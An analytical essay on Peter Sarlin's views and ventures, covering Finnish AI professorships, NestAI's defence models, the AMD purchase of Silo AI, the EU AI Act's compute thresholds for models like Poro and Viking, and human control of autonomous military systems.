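Sarlin has also put his own money into this. In October 2024, FCAI's *Finland is strongly investing in AI and establishing an ELLIS Institute* (2024) announced a new national centre for machine learning research, part of the European ELLIS network. The Finnish state committed €46 million through 2028, including start-up costs, and Sarlin's foundation promised €10 million for professorships there.

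The following January, his Foundation PS announced 13 professorships at 13 Finnish universities, with additional support for the ELLIS Institute. Sarlin told The Innovator that a foundation that gives grants out of its investment profits works slowly, so he chose to fund permanent posts from the start. Each professor should attract further research money and recruit a group. Åbo Akademi University's *Peter Sarlin’s substantial donation to strengthen AI research in Finland* says the money will go towards "part of the establishment" of its new post, so the university presumably has to fund the rest.

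The plan fits his diagnosis well in one respect, because no foreign company can buy a chair at a Finnish university. It fits less well with his advice that Europe should strengthen a few hubs such as Paris and Helsinki. The recipients include the University of Lapland, the National Defence University and the University of the Arts Helsinki. Spreading the posts brings AI research into more fields, but it also means most of the new professors won't work near each other. The foundation hopes a network connecting them will make up for this. By Sarlin's own account, their research will create little economic value until a company puts it into a product.

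He doesn't insist that the companies that train these people be European. He points out that many researchers in Paris took jobs at American-owned labs and went on to "contribute back" by founding companies such as Mistral AI and H Company, which develops AI agents. Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Paris is a good example, but it is a large city with plenty of investors and several such labs, and we can't tell from two famous start-ups how many other researchers moved to California.

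### Defence

In February 2026 Sarlin was more optimistic about Europe's entrepreneurs. "I think Europe today has the ambition and the willingness to take risk", he said in Antler's podcast *Peter Sarlin on Building the Future* (2026). In May he told Tech.eu that Qutwo was building "the platform for the next AI paradigm", by which he meant AI that uses quantum computing. If that change comes, Europe could reasonably hope to compete from the start instead of chasing leaders who are years ahead.

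The defence argument is more urgent. In June 2026 the US government suspended the export of Anthropic's best models, and foreign users lost access. A few weeks later NestAI released its first military models, one for drones and one for planning and running whole missions. Sarlin mentioned "significant concern about owning and controlling the model layer in defence" and presented NestAI as the answer (Nugent, 2026, *Peter Sarlin’s NestAI wants to help Europe reduce reliance on foreign models*).

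Sarlin also has a technical reason for wanting control over AI models. A self-driving car has to handle roads that look different in winter, but on a battlefield the enemy deliberately changes the landscape, and a bombed town no longer matches its map. An army therefore has to keep retraining its models, as Ukraine does with research centres linked directly to the front. This is hard when a foreign company runs the model on its own servers and can change or withdraw it.

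### Should Europe build its own frontier models?

Sarlin told Nugent that NestAI doesn't intend to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI on frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, and will specialise instead. This puts him between people who think Europe should buy its general models from America and those who want it to train its own.

Simon Grimm and a co-author argue for buying rather than building in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, written just after the June suspension. Meta will spend $125 billion on chips this year, more than Germany spends on defence, and has offered researchers salaries of over $100 million, yet it still trails the leaders. They see little reason to think that a European project would do better. France and Germany tried to build a rival to Google in 2005, but they quarrelled and split the project in two, and both halves had ended by 2013.

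They also argue that the second-best model earns little, because a slightly better tool can decide who wins in law, trading or business competition, so customers want the best one available. Mistral's reported revenue earlier in the year was less than 1% of Anthropic's. A European lab would therefore have to spend billions to catch up while earning almost nothing. Grimm and his co-author would rather see Europe become such an important customer that American companies lobby against cutting it off, as Nvidia lobbies for permission to sell chips to China. They accept, however, that European labs could catch up if progress slowed.

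This is persuasive for most businesses. A retailer that loses its favourite model can switch to a slightly worse one. It's much less persuasive for an army, which may need the model most during the crisis in which a foreign government blocks it, when lobbying wouldn't restore access in time. Grimm and his co-author think Washington used export controls because they were the easiest way to shut the model down for everyone, including Americans. They may be right that Europe wasn't the target, but a Finnish commander would still have lost the model.

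Helmholtz, Germany's largest research organisation, argues the opposite. It says that whoever builds a frontier model can use it first and withhold it for as long as they like, while everyone else "must make do with whatever is made available to them". It adds that building one gives researchers an understanding they can't get from using other people's models. The EU has chosen a group led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open frontier model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

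Sarlin's position has a real weakness, as the Helmholtz argument shows. Specialised models often start from general ones, as Poro 2 did from Llama, so without strong general models Europe may end up with weaker specialised ones too. But Meta's difficulties suggest that Europe is unlikely to take the lead at any price it would pay. Researchers would still learn a great deal from a cheaper European model somewhat behind the frontier, and developers would have a starting point that no foreign company controls. Sarlin's approach is far cheaper still, but it leaves Europe in control of much less of the AI it uses.

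### The sale to AMD

AMD (2024) announced on 10 July that it would buy Silo AI for about $665 million in cash. TNW's *US chip giant AMD to buy European LLM leader Silo AI* (2024) converts this to €614 million, so accounts that give the price as €665 million overstate it. AMD completed the purchase on 12 August. Silo AI became part of AMD's Artificial Intelligence Group, and Sarlin continued to lead Silo AI, reporting to the group's head, Vamsi Boppana.

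Silo AI had about 300 AI scientists and engineers, so the price works out to roughly $2.2 million per person. It was also far more than the roughly $125 million AMD had invested in a dozen other AI companies over the previous year. Several outlets called the deal the largest acquisition ever of a European AI company, while M&M Growth Partners said more cautiously that it was the largest since Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

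Reactions in Europe were mixed. Nokia and Finland's national computing centre praised Silo AI, but in AMD's own press release. Techzine's *AMD targets Europe with acquisition of Silo AI for 665 million* welcomed the deal and suggested that Europe might need a company like AMD to develop AI in its own way. TNW was less enthusiastic, quoting Sarlin's description of multilingual models as part of "Europe’s digital infrastructure" and adding that Silo AI's models would now be part of an American company. OODA Loop, summarising a Financial Times report, noted that regulators in Brussels and the UK had been scrutinising Silicon Valley's purchases more closely, and that investors were looking for a European champion to rival OpenAI.

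When The Innovator's editor told Sarlin that her first thought about the sale had been "oh no", he replied that it was "a very deliberate decision". He said Silo AI didn't have to sell and wasn't looking for a buyer. It would keep its headquarters in Finland, and he believed it could "create even more value as part of AMD". He had told CBN that the company would also keep to its plans for European language models.

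The objection is that an American company now decides what Silo AI does. But the sale affected some parts of European AI sovereignty much more than others:

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Released Poro and Viking models | Free for anyone to use | Free for anyone to use |
| Headquarters | Finland | Finland |
| Final say over new models | Silo AI's owners | AMD |
| Choice of chips | Silo AI's own | Focus on AMD's |
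| Profits | Silo AI's owners | AMD's shareholders |

Sarlin's defence holds up on jobs. He put the staff at a little over 300 in November 2023, and Business Finland (2025) and Antler's 2026 podcast page both still gave over 300 AI scientists, so the researchers didn't leave for California. But he also told The Innovator that AMD was "committed to expanding our activities". The staff figures are rounded, but they show little sign of growth, while NestAI reached 200 people in about a year.

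He was less successful in keeping his promise about language models. In April 2024 Silo AI planned to cover every official EU language by the end of the year. But Poro 2 was a Finnish version of an American model, and the publicly funded OpenEuroLLM project took over the aim of covering every EU language. The schedule was so ambitious that Silo AI might well have missed it even if it had stayed independent.

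The Finnish government evidently still regards the lab as a national asset. In May 2025 Business Finland, the state's innovation funding agency, awarded AMD Silo AI €15 million to lead a five-year programme with Finnish companies and universities. Sarlin estimated the programme's total effect on research and development at around €100 million. Recipients of this funding are expected to increase their research in Finland substantially, so the grant should keep work in the country. It also means Finnish taxpayers are subsidising a unit of a large American company.

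The sale fits Sarlin's views on talent quite well. Kaj-Mikael Björk went from Silo AI to co-found Qutwo, and NestAI has hired former Silo AI staff, much as researchers from American labs in Paris went on to found Mistral. Sarlin's new companies also benefit from the reputation and money the sale brought him.

The sale is much harder to reconcile with his claim that Europe is missing technology companies that can grow large. Silo AI was one of the few candidates, and he told The Innovator that its mission was to "build Europe’s flagship AI company". Altor had invested in June 2022 with the same ambition and sold two years later. Sarlin can fairly answer that a research consultancy was never going to become a giant, and that AMD gave it customers it couldn't have reached alone. But if most of the value goes to whoever owns the products, as he says, much of the value of Silo AI's future work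 now goes to AMD.

NestAI still depends on AMD for some of its computing power, and AMD lists export regulations among the risks to its business. Europe could therefore own NestAI's models and still need American consent for the next generation of chips. Sarlin accepted that dependence, but in 2025, while still running AMD Silo AI, he founded a separate company for his defence business, which suggests he also thinks ownership matters when the customer is a European army.

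## What does he say about the AI Act and the risks of AI?

Sarlin wants Europe to regulate AI, but he would rather it regulate particular uses than the technology itself. His main worry about the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is that it could slow down the software companies he thinks Europe needs. He has said much less about the dangers of AI. In early 2024 he dismissed the debate about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, as irrelevant to the technology of the day, and he doesn't seem to have returned to the subject since.

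### The op-ed in Kauppalehti

Sarlin explained his worry in an op-ed for Kauppalehti, Finland's largest business newspaper, soon after the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024. Silo AI published an English version. He starts from his usual view that much of AI's value goes to the companies that build it into their products, and to the countries where they do it. If Europe has few such companies, he argues, Europeans will become skilled users of ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot while the profits go elsewhere.

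Sarlin says that rules on AI are mostly rules on "companies with software products", and that "we desperately need" these companies "for economic growth". He accepts that regulation should make AI safe, but wants it to leave room for innovation too. He says it "remains to be seen" whether the AI Act will slow European companies down.

This is a milder and vaguer complaint than many founders make. He doesn't name a provision that would hurt a software company or estimate what compliance would cost. The law firm Cooley points out in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* that the Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. Microsoft therefore has to follow the same rules as a start-up in Helsinki, but the start-up has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork, and can't easily avoid the rules by launching elsewhere first.

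### Regulating uses or models

He had been more specific in January 2024, before a start-up conference in Estonia. As Rumberg reported in *Peter Sarlin from Silo AI on building a European AI flagship*, he favoured rules for each industry and use over a general law on AI. He regards AI as a label for several technologies with a similar purpose, so a general law has to define methods, and experts don't agree on the definitions. He thought most of the Act was moving in the right direction, but the late addition of rules for foundation models bothered him. Developers can adapt these models to many tasks, and the Act calls them general-purpose AI models.

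He also thought companies could invest with more confidence once the rules were in place, because they would know what the rules were. Critics of the Act often leave out this benefit.

The EU has since undermined that benefit. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish its guidelines on which models they cover until July, as SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) reported. The rules for high-risk systems were due on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them, took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The delay gave companies more than a year of extra time even if they had ignored the deadline, so those that had prepared on time had spent their money earlier than they needed to.

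In February 2025 Sarlin told The Innovator that Europe should focus on "clear implementation of existing laws", and that he hoped for simpler rules for growing companies. He also wanted public and private money for "moonshot" projects. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* similarly presents simplification as more precise rules and clearer responsibilities rather than deregulation. A delay gives companies time but doesn't make the rules clearer. Sarlin doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the postponement.

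### What would the Act require of Silo AI?

Sarlin doubted that regulators could define foundation models well. The Commission largely avoided the problem by relying on the number of operations used in training. Under its guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, this is roughly the amount needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The Act itself sets a much higher threshold for systemic risk, meaning that a model could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

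Anyone can estimate where a model falls from its size and the amount of text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. That gives

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For Poro 34B, this is 6 × 34 billion × 1 trillion, or about 2 × 10²³. The table applies the same formula to the other models.

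| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of the 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viking 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10²³ | 0.8% |
| Viking 13B | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.6% |
| Poro 34B | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ | 2% |
| Viking 33B | 33 billion | 2 trillion | 4.0 × 10²³ | 4% |
| Poro 2 70B (added training only) | 70 billion | 165 billion | 0.7 × 10²³ | 0.7% |

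Poro 34B and the two larger Viking models therefore count as general-purpose models, but they are far below the threshold for systemic risk. Viking 7B is below even the threshold for general-purpose models.

The developer of a general-purpose model must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Open models can be exempt from the first two duties if they have a free and open licence, are not monetised, and make their parameters, architecture and usage information public, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Monetisation includes charging for commercial use and collecting users' personal data for anything other than security, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases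 AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. SiloGen's business of adapting models for paying clients doesn't appear to do either, since anyone could download Poro for free.

For Poro 34B, Silo AI would need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. It had already done most of the work voluntarily when it chose and documented Poro's data. Viking would take more effort because its data is less well documented. The work isn't urgent for either model, because the Act gave developers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

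AMD Silo AI probably has no such duties for Poro 2. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the Commission's rough test is whether the change used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Poro 2 has the same number of parameters as the Llama model it started from, so the computing can be compared by counting training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and the Finnish team added 165 billion, or roughly 1%. Training a European model from scratch therefore involves more regulation than adapting an American one, which is odd if the goal is sovereignty over models, but the difference is small as long as the European model is open.

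These duties are too light to have held Silo AI back much. Sarlin's complaint about definitions is more justified, because a small company has to read 36 pages of guidelines to learn that the Act requires little of it. CADE adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding, although the EU's AI Office bases its enforcement on them.

The AI Act would place a heavier burden on a European laboratory at the frontier. A model of Poro's size would cross the systemic-risk threshold if it were trained on about 50 trillion tokens, and an open licence wouldn't exempt it from the extra duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its developer would have to notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. But Sarlin has ruled out having NestAI compete at that level.

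### High-risk products and the case for regulating models

Many of Silo AI's customers face stricter rules than Silo AI itself, because the Act puts most of its duties on high-risk systems. A company that sells such a system must, among other things, identify and address foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, manage its data properly, and keep logs of what the system does (Verfassungsblog, 2024). These duties also apply to high-risk products built on open models such as Poro.

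Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as recruitment, education, biometrics and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules. Silo AI worked with Philips on cancer diagnostics, and a medical device for that purpose could fall into the later group. Philips would have the legal duties as the seller, but it would expect a contractor that built the AI to supply much of the evidence.

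Sarlin is therefore right in his op-ed about who bears most of the burden. But the rules he prefers, which cover specific uses of AI, would put it on the same companies. Those rules apply to whoever sells AI for those uses, and these sellers are the software companies he wants to protect. Rules for models move some of the work to model developers, and the developers of the most capable models are usually large American firms.

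The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, made this case in *Protect the EU AI Act* in late 2023. Germany, France and Italy had proposed to exempt foundation models from binding rules and rely on codes of conduct instead, apparently to protect companies such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The institute replied that choices about data and design affect every product built on a model, and companies using the model can't undo them. If the training data is biased, for example, an application developer can filter some of the results but can't retrain the model. It also can't run safety tests that need access to the model's internals. Without legal duties, the model's developer has little reason to do this work, and smaller companies must deal with the consequences. The European Digital SME Alliance had raised the same concern on behalf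 of 45,000 businesses.

This answers Sarlin's point about software companies well. A Finnish start-up that builds on an American model needs information that only the American developer has, so it benefits if the law requires the developer to provide it. But the institute's argument doesn't answer his point about definitions. Counting operations is a simple but crude way to judge danger, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing. The argument is also less relevant to a model like Poro, whose data and code anyone can inspect. The Act exempts open models from some duties for this reason, and its heaviest requirements apply only to models far larger than anything Silo AI trained.

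### Superintelligence and machine-written text

In the opening sentence of the op-ed, Sarlin says public debate about AI tends to drift into "dystopian scenarios" such as "uncontrolled superintelligence". He then turns to the economic benefits without arguing that the fear is mistaken.

In a fuller answer to Rumberg, he said the technology of the time "is not exposing us to existential risks", although nobody knew what would come later. He described language models as word prediction tools that develop broader abilities because these help them predict. In his view they were "not a direct step towards artificial general intelligence or superintelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He added that neither he nor OpenAI knew what would lead to AGI.

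His conclusion doesn't follow from his description. Developers train a model to predict the next word, but this doesn't limit what the model has to learn to do it well. Predicting the last line of a correct proof, for example, is much easier for a model that can follow the proof. Sarlin concedes much of this in his remark about broader abilities. His judgement about existential risk was also explicitly about the models of January 2024. Language models have become far more capable since then, so we can infer little from it about his view of today's models.

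Deception was the danger he did take seriously. He thought AI could now pass the Turing test, meaning people couldn't tell whether they were dealing with a human or a machine. He expected this to produce a very large amount of information of unknown accuracy and purpose, and called it a "significant risk" that needed regulation. A few months later, in the op-ed, he listed AI's destabilising effect on democracy among the dystopian scenarios.

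This risk is hard to handle with the industry-by-industry rules he prefers. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, which helps when an identifiable company runs it, but much less when someone downloads an open model and posts its output anonymously. Poro made it easier for everyone to generate fluent Finnish, including people who want to deceive Finns. The benefits may outweigh that risk, especially now that so many other models write good Finnish, but Sarlin doesn't seem to have discussed this tradeoff or said anything substantial about other kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks.

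In July 2026 Sarlin told Ruotuväki, the Finnish Defence Forces' magazine, that there is "no general artificial intelligence that always works in all environments". Nordic Defence Sector's *NestAI trains AI models for Europe's defence* quotes the remark in English. He was arguing for specialised military models that armies keep updating, so the remark is weak evidence of what he now thinks about AGI.

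### Human control of military AI

Most of NestAI's defence work is outside the AI Act. Teknologiateollisuus' *EU tekoälyasetus* (2026), a guide from Finland's technology industry federation, notes that the Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk systems therefore doesn't apply to a military drone. International humanitarian law still applies, and the AI Act could cover NestAI's civilian products, such as those for inspection.

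Sarlin comes closest to setting a safety standard for this work in Business Finland's *NestAI’s develops physical AI for unmanned systems* (2025), where he says that AI and autonomous systems in critical environments must be "robust, transparent and reliable at all times". These requirements are sensible, but they don't rule out drones that choose their own targets.

When Sarlin talks about control of military AI, he usually means control by European countries. He wants the development of military systems to stay "in the hands of the nations who operate the systems", he said in The Next Web's *Finland’s NestAI is building the AI layer Europe’s militaries want to own* (2026). National control is separate from human control, since an army could own all its software and still let drones attack without human approval.

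NestAI's products make human control a practical problem. Nordic Defence Sector reports that its models should keep unmanned systems working when satellite navigation fails, communications break down or sensors give false information. NestAI says in a press release that the models let such systems make independent decisions. Once a drone has lost contact, its operator can't approve or stop an attack, so the army has to set any limits in advance.

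NestAI has also partnered with FORCIT, a Finnish explosives company, to connect FORCIT's sensors and munitions to NestAI's software. Nordic Defence Sector's *FORCIT and NestAI in AI collaboration for A2/AD* describes the aim as turning passive area denial systems, which keep an enemy out of an area, into coordinated networks. Someone will have to decide whether such a network may set off a munition by itself.

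Neither Sarlin nor NestAI appears to have said publicly whether a person must approve each attack. The armed forces may intend to decide that themselves. Major General Viktor Kalnitski of the Estonian Defence Forces told The Next Web that working with NestAI should speed up the "responsible adoption" of AI in command and unmanned systems, but the article doesn't include his definition of "responsible".
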